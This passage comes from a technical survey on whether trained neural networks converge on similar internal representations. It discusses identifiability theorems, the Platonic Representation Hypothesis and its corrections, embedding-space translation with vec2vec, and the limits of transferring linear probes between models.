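The shape of the data probably matters a great deal here. The classes have no gaps between them, so a point moving around the circle passes directly from each slice into the next. The embedding moves continuously too, so if the network classifies points near the boundaries correctly, the embedding must also pass directly from one class's region into the next. The classes therefore appear around the embedding ring in the same order as in the data. The counterexample requires the embedding to jump at a boundary.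 A network could approximate a jump by changing very quickly there, but it would probably misclassify some points along the way. CIFAR-10 leaves more freedom in how the classes are arranged, because few photographs fall between classes such as frog and ship.

### When the data determine the representation

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger and colleagues describe data for which the best possible classifier has only one representation, up to a linear map. They assume that each input x comes from a hidden unit vector z, and that different hidden vectors produce different inputs. Each class c has a central unit vector v_c. The hidden vectors of its examples are scattered around v_c with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster.

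If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as

p(c | x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z), where the sum is over all classes c′.

This is a softmax model with embedding z and unembeddings κv_c. A classifier of the same dimension that minimises the cross-entropy must have the same output distribution as this model. By the exact theorem, its embedding is a linear transformation of z, provided the class vectors point in enough different directions. The embeddings of any two such classifiers are therefore linearly related, because both recover the same hidden vectors z up to a linear transformation.

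This guarantee applies only at the exact minimum. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) cite it as one that may need further assumptions to apply to trained networks. Simulations by Reizinger and colleagues support this concern. The team trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from 100 classes, with five-dimensional hidden vectors. A linear map from the learned embeddings explained 99.7 per cent of the variance in the hidden vectors at κ = 5 and κ = 10, but only 65.5 per cent at κ = 50.

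Here κ is the length of the unembeddings, so raising it weakens the constraint on the representation, as raising ρ does in the four-token example. At κ = 50, the scatter within classes makes up about 8 per cent of the variance in the hidden vectors, so a network that lost all of that scatter could still score about 92. A score of 65.5 suggests that the networks also put the classes in the wrong places relative to one another. The small training set may have contributed. Reizinger and colleagues saw a similar drop in a self-supervised version of the experiment and tentatively attributed it to examples lying too close to their class centres.

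They also trained networks to name the category of an object in an image, then fitted linear probes to predict the object's other properties. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, a probe on a trained ResNet-18 predicted the object's size with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it applies only when each hidden variable affects the class probabilities, and in this dataset an object's category doesn't depend on its size.

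A likely explanation is that the architecture passes on much of the information in an image whether or not the labels require it. The ResNet-18 had 512 dimensions in which to keep that information, whereas the students that lost bird attributes in the SUB distillation experiment had only ten. Probing an untrained network would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. Reizinger and colleagues made this comparison in their experiment on ImageNet photographs and could read a few properties, such as how dark the image was, even from untrained networks.

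### Small weights and noise

Training may also favour networks with small weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out what this would do in a very simple network. The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix W₂ to get the output. Training minimises the squared error, and there is no softmax. As in a softmax model, the hidden layer's coordinates are arbitrary. The hidden layer can also contain features of the input that have no effect on the output.

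Braun and colleagues compare representations using the inner products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. Under this measure, as with CKA, two linearly equivalent networks can count as different, and networks that compute the same function can have almost any representation. To demonstrate this, the researchers arranged the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

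Requiring the network to tolerate noisy inputs doesn't remove this freedom, because the extra error depends only on the product W₂W₁. Requiring it to perform well on new data doesn't remove it either. Noise in the weights has a different effect. If the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled, the extra error depends on

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X is the matrix of all inputs. This is the total squared size of the hidden vectors and the output weights.

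A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output can return 1 for an input of 1 with weights of 1 and 1, or with weights of 10 and 0.1. Input noise affects both networks equally, because the product of the weights is 1 in each. Weight noise does far more damage to the second network, because that damage grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second. Braun and colleagues prove that all the networks that solve a task with the smallest possible sum have the same inner products between hidden vectors. They suggest that the common tendency of training to favour small weights could make representations similar for this reason.

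They found a comparable freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They moved the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. This is possible because the network's ten outputs depend on at most ten directions in the hidden layer, which leaves at least 1,014 that don't affect them, so the diversity condition fails. When Braun and colleagues expanded networks like this one in ways that preserved their outputs exactly, for example by adding hidden units with no effect on the output, the networks lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights.

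A preference for small weights could explain why networks with the same outputs also share lengths and angles, which the exact theorem leaves undetermined. It doesn't explain why networks with nearly the same outputs would be linearly related. In the four-token example, the vectors have the same lengths in both models, so a penalty on their size doesn't favour either model. The second model is the first with two tokens and their contexts relabelled, so noise in the unembeddings also does the same average damage to both. Only something that treats the tokens differently can favour one arrangement over the other. The inputs can do this when some classes look more alike than others. Random starting weights can too, but they would make separate runs differ.

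### Shared data and tasks

If the inputs help determine the arrangement, networks that share more training data should be more alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by training pairs of networks on datasets that shared a chosen proportion of examples. They used image classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct images) and small GPT-style language models, and measured similarity with CKA. In nearly every setting, pairs that shared more data were more similar.

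Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the data the same. They made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the highest, both learned to name the full combination of shape, digit and colour. Similarity increased with task overlap too, and across their experiments the association was strongest when networks shared both data and task.

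But the number of classes in this design also increases with overlap, from 8 for one network and 10 for the other to 800 for both. Eight labels can determine at most seven directions of the last layer, whereas 800 could determine all 512 in a ResNet-18. Finer labels might therefore make two networks more similar even if their tasks had no more in common. Comparing two networks that both learn only the eight shapes would help separate the two effects, because they would share a task completely but have few labels.

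An earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), also found that networks trained on the same task were the most similar, but how similar they were depended on the task. They were less similar when the task had several different solutions. One such task is XOR, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two features is present. Two networks can solve XOR in such different ways that the distances between hidden vectors in one are negatively correlated with those in the other. But the distances were positively correlated in the networks trained on XOR, so training can't simply have led to one or another of these opposed solutions at random.

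### Training objectives

Vision models are useful for studying the effect of the training objective, because developers train them with several different objectives. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 pretrained models on 23 image datasets. The models included supervised classifiers, self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, and image-text models, which learn to match images with captions. The researchers calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each dataset. Pairs that were most similar on one dataset were usually also the most similar on another, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets.

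Image-text models had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture. Self-supervised models were less alike, but their relative similarities were the most consistent across datasets. Relative similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. Architecture and model size affected this consistency much less than the type of training did.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of the training objective and the training data, because developers chose both together. For example, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was a supervised classifier. Part of the similarity between image-text models may therefore come from the data they share, which would fit the results of Li and colleagues.

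Ciernik and colleagues also compared similarity with accuracy. On ImageNet-1k, which covers a wide variety of objects and scenes, many pairs of models were accurate but dissimilar. They found no such pairs on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers. They suggest that varied images offer more ways to reach the right answer, including clues from the background, while telling closely related classes apart requires particular features. Similarly, in the CIFAR-10 runs, the classes that were hard to tell apart kept their places while the others moved. However, some dissimilar pairs on ImageNet-1k may be closer to a linear relation than their CKA scores suggest.

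## What this means for claims that models converge on the same representation

Researchers who find that trained models resemble each other sometimes go further and claim that good models converge on the same representation. "The same" can mean that the final-layer vectors agree up to a linear map, that both models place the same inputs close together, that the features of one model have counterparts in the other, or that both models encode the hidden state of the process behind the data. The results on output distributions support some of these claims much better than others:

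| What two models are said to share | If their outputs are identical | If their KL divergence is small | If their logit distance is small compared with the spread of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer vectors, up to a linear map | Yes, under the diversity condition | Not necessarily | Approximately |
| Which inputs are close together | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
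| Concepts that a linear probe can read from the final layer | Yes, under the diversity condition | Not necessarily | Approximately |
| Individual neurons | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| A linear encoding of the hidden state in the final layer | Both have it or neither does | Not necessarily | Approximately |

These guarantees apply only to the last layer, and only to models that assign probabilities to the same tokens in the same contexts. Most also require equal dimensions, although the bound on canonical correlations doesn't. None of them applies to comparisons between a language model and an image model, which share neither inputs nor outputs.

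### Neighbours, features and hidden states

Two models with identical outputs can differ in which inputs are neighbours, because a change of coordinates can alter the angles between embeddings while leaving every probability unchanged. Suppose three contexts have embeddings at angles of 20, 45 and 75 degrees, so the middle one is closest in angle to the first. Tripling every vertical coordinate moves them to about 48, 72 and 85 degrees, and the middle one is now closest to the third.

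Two models can also share neighbours without being linearly related. In the five-token example, rearranging the tokens brings both canonical correlations to zero. Suppose each token has 100 contexts in a tight cluster around it, and that the clusters all have the same shape and move with their tokens. Every context then has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, but the correlations are still zero. Evidence about neighbours is therefore not enough to establish or rule out linear equivalence.

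For features, it matters whether the claim is about concepts or neurons. Linear probes work equally well on models with identical outputs, but identical outputs imply nothing about single neurons, because the matrix A can mix the coordinates in any way. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) distinguishes methods that align whole representations, up to transformations such as rotations, from dictionary-learning methods, which look for individual concepts and assume that only a few are active at once. Sparsity can single out individual directions, as in the theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues.

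Shai and colleagues tested a version of the hidden-state claim in 2024. They trained transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states, and reported that the models' internal vectors linearly encode belief states, which are the probabilities of each hidden state given the sequence so far. This result is evidence about what training produces, because low loss alone doesn't imply it. Under the diversity condition, exact prediction would fix the final layer up to a linear map, but nearly exact prediction would not. Even exact prediction would make the final layer linear in the log-ratios of next-token probabilities, whereas the probabilities themselves are linear in the belief state. Two belief states that imply the same next-token probabilities would also have the same final-layer embedding.

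### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known universality claim combines shared neighbours with a shared model of the world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different modalities, such as text and images. They argue that photographs and sentences record the same events, so a model that captures the statistics of either well enough also captures something about the events, and that larger models trained on more tasks do this better. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall.

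Their main measure is a neighbour score. For each input, they find the ten nearest neighbours in each of two models and calculate the proportion that the two lists share. The score is the average of this proportion over all inputs, so it is 1 if the lists always match. They applied it to 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places, and also tested the models on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar neighbours.

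Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. Language models with lower loss had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the highest alignment score was only about 0.16. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

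Their first attempts with CKA, which compares all the inner products in one model with those in the other, showed only a very weak trend, even among models of one modality. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how far apart a model represents an orange and Bill Gates. The logit distance is strict in a similar way, since it is small only if the models also agree on tokens that almost never occur. Similarity under either measure supports a strong conclusion, but the result may depend on details that training did little to constrain.

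Huh and colleagues also measured different vectors from those in the identifiability theorem, which applies to the last layer's vector at the last token. For each pair of models, they compared all the layers and kept the highest score, and they averaged the language model's vectors over all the tokens in a caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong alignment.

### An argument from an idealised world

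Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They imagine a world of discrete events, each with exactly one image and one caption. A contrastive model learns to distinguish pairs of records that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the minimum of its loss, the inner product of two records' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the log of how much more often the two records occur together than they would by chance. It is the same for captions as for images, so image models and caption models would learn the same inner products, apart from the constant.

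This conclusion is stronger than linear equivalence. The contrastive model uses one function for both vectors in the inner product, so A and A⁻ᵀ must be equal, which restricts A to rotations and reflections. These preserve distances. A next-token predictor has separate embeddings and unembeddings, so A need not preserve distances.

The argument holds only if the model reaches the exact minimum. If two events almost never occur together, an inner product of −10 gives nearly the same loss as one of −20. Near-optimal contrastive models can therefore differ on such pairs, just as near-optimal language models can differ on unlikely tokens. The argument also requires images and captions to contain the same information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that they usually don't. A caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that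 the amount of shared information limits alignment, and they found that longer captions raised the alignment scores.

Some critics think the hypothesis is unclear about what representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if an internal state is active for both horses and cows seen at a distance, correlations alone don't show whether it represents horses or a wider category. Both objections apply to the hidden-state claim, but they leave open whether two models have similar vectors, whatever those vectors represent.

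### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations have no real similarity. The expected CKA between unrelated representations grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. By a rough calculation, two sets of noise compared on 1,024 inputs have a linear CKA of about 0.5 with 1,024 dimensions and about 0.8 with 4,096. The effect is smaller for real representations, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. The neighbour score has a chance level of about 0.01 regardless of the number of dimensions. Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers also tends to give deep models higher scores, because they have more pairs.

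To correct the score, they shuffle one model's inputs, so that each image is paired with the wrong caption, and recalculate it. They repeat this 200 times and find the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. They then set scores below this level to 0, keep a perfect score at 1, and rescale the scores in between. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum after each shuffle.

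They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and correlated the scores with the language models' performance. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best rotation. It stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no alignment after correction, so the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports a link between performance and similarity only for the neighbour score.

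Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because if all distances between inputs are the same in two models, each input's nearest neighbours must be the same too. A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, so their results weaken the evidence for a shared global geometry but don't rule one out.

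### How local are the shared neighbourhoods?

With only 1,024 images, even an image's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour.

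A larger collection makes the task harder, but that is only part of the explanation, because pairs of models with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the score for images and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original score measured agreement about broad groups. On this reading, the neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are not very local.

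Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. It partly did when they measured capability by how well the models predict text. But when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. Alignment with DINOv2 seemed to have levelled off. They varied only the language models, so the result might differ if the vision model improved too.

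They then looked for what images and text share, using ImageNet photographs and generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between the modalities was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA, which correlates the two models' lists of distances between all pairs of inputs. Lengthening the captions beyond 100 to 250 words hardly increased agreement. Language models represented the fine detail in very similar ways, so text does contain consistent detail, but vision models organise it differently.

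Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share coarse structure but not fine structure. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between the modalities, measured by RSA, was 77 to 85 per cent of the agreement between vision models, a larger share than for the whole set. Other results fit better, such as agreement peaking when they keep only the three strongest directions of variation.

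Real models seem to share much more than clusters, even across modalities. If they shared only clusters, and arranged them as freely as the five-token counterexample allows, the distances between class averages could be unrelated. These distances had a correlation of 0.79 between images and text, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. But this similarity was measured directly, not inferred from the models' losses.

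*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) looks for shared structure by comparing the directions of differences between vectors, rather than the vectors' positions. This is closer to what the exact theorem determines, because an invertible linear map keeps parallel differences parallel.

### Translating between embedding spaces

If two models arrange texts in a similar enough pattern, it should be possible to match their vectors without knowing which texts produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a translator built to do this. It takes a million vectors from one text-embedding model and a million from another, computed from different texts. Each model has one small network that converts its vectors to a common space and another that converts them back.

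The training objectives require that translated vectors be hard to distinguish from real ones, that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, and that the inner products between vectors stay roughly the same. In an experiment on one pair of models, removing any one of these objectives reduced the rate of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator by checking whether each translated vector was closer to its true target than to any other of 8,192 candidates. For models built on different pretrained networks, the true target was closest in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with almost none before translation. For models that shared the same pretrained network, BERT, the true target was already closest at least 99 per cent of the time without translation, so those pairs provide little evidence of universality.

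Cosine similarity is a less reliable sign of success. It was as high as 0.92 between translated and true vectors. But for one pair of models, a rival method scored 0.85 without matching any text correctly, while vec2vec scored 0.87 and matched 93 per cent. Results were also less consistent on unfamiliar data. On medical records, one translator had a cosine similarity of 0.82 but matched only 1 per cent of records. Translating into the text vectors of CLIP, an image-text model, gave between 0 and 35 per cent correct matches. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

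*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), which introduced vec2vec, concludes that text models share a universal geometry that a translator can learn. The matches between different pretrained networks are strong evidence of shared structure, because the translator had no paired embeddings of the same text to memorise. But vec2vec is nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that the models are linearly equivalent. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations. Text-embedding models, unlike next-token predictors, are also designed to place texts with similar meanings close together, which gives them an additional reason to agree about distances.

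### From good predictions to shared representations

The counterexamples don't undermine the neighbour scores, the translation experiments or stitching experiments, because none of these relies on inferring similar representations from good predictions. In stitching experiments, researchers connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer with a bias. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which the combined model still performed well, including some that connected a vision model to a language model. They also cite "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in many vision models. These findings apply to the models, layers and inputs that the researchers tested. Stitching also shows only that the linear layer passes on what the task requires, which may be less than the whole representation.

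The inference does matter when people expect the next, better model to be more similar because its loss will be lower. Huh and colleagues partly rely on it, citing a 2018 theoretical result that they summarise as showing that models with similar outputs have similar internal activations. For final-layer embeddings compared up to a linear map, that claim can't be true in general if "similar outputs" means a small KL divergence.

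Requiring every token to have at least some minimum probability τ helps very little. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that their bound on the logit distance is useful only when the KL divergence is of the order of τ or smaller, and that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, but the KL divergence between Sarkar and Deka's closest student and its teacher was more than half a nat.

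Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The counterexamples limit how much the first two reasons can explain, because dissimilar pairs exist however many tokens the models have to predict and however large they are. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can compute the same mapping on the training data and represent it differently, and they appeal to simplicity to explain why this doesn't happen. A preference for simple functions could in principle exclude the dissimilar pairs, but whether it does so in practice is an empirical question.

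Defenders of universality can reply that the pathological pairs don't arise among real models. Some evidence supports this, including the greater similarity of Nielsen and colleagues' wider networks and the fixed positions of easily confused classes. But their KL students on the synthetic task show that ordinary training can produce dissimilar pairs. If the reply is right, universality depends on how people train models, and a new architecture or objective could end it without reducing accuracy.

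Defenders can also say that the similarity is nonlinear. This weaker claim is nearly trivial unless the map is restricted, because some function converts one model's vectors to the other's whenever each model gives different inputs different vectors. Such a function exists even for the two models in the four-token example. The claim is more informative if the map has to preserve neighbours, or if a translator has to find it without paired examples.

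Agreement in behaviour can't replace these measurements. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models agreed in behaviour although their internal representations were misaligned.

### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Interpretability researchers would benefit if a probe fitted to one model also worked on another. If the two models are linearly equivalent, researchers can transfer a final-layer probe using only algebra. Since f(x) = A f′(x), a probe with weight vector w on the first model becomes a probe with weight vector Aᵀw and the same bias on the second.

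When the outputs are only similar, we can run the same contexts through both models and fit a matrix B by least squares. If R(x) = f(x) − B f′(x) is the remaining error, the transferred probe's score is wrong by w·R(x). Only the error along the probe's direction affects its score, and that error can be large even when the models are very similar overall. In a 1,000-dimensional layer, 990 canonical correlations of 1 and ten of 0 have a mean of 0.99, but a probe along one of the ten directions with zero correlation would fail completely.

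The fit also minimises the average error over contexts, so it can be poor on unusual ones. A transferred probe for harmful requests might fail on those requests if they were rare in the data used to fit B. Testing the probe only on ordinary contexts wouldn't reveal this failure.

Many probes read middle layers, where even identical outputs don't guarantee similar representations. Whether a probe transfers between models at those layers depends on what training happens to produce. Tsatsos's probes don't test transfer between unrelated models, because his distilled models started from the base models' weights.

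The closest available evidence on unrelated models comes from Jha and colleagues. They tried to identify the topics of tweets and the diseases in medical records by comparing translated vectors with the target model's embeddings of the topic or disease names. On tweets, translated vectors did about as well as the target model's own vectors. On medical records, when the models had different pretrained networks, the top ten guesses included a correct disease for only 9 to 36 per cent of records, compared with 76 to 100 per cent for the models' own vectors. The translator was trained on questions and Wikipedia text, which are very different from medical records.

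A safer approach is to collect labelled examples for the second model and fit a new probe to compare with the transferred one. If the new probe works and the transferred one doesn't, the concept is still linearly readable but the map between the models is wrong. If both fail, the second model may have lost the concept, as the KL students lost the bird attributes, and a better linear map wouldn't help.
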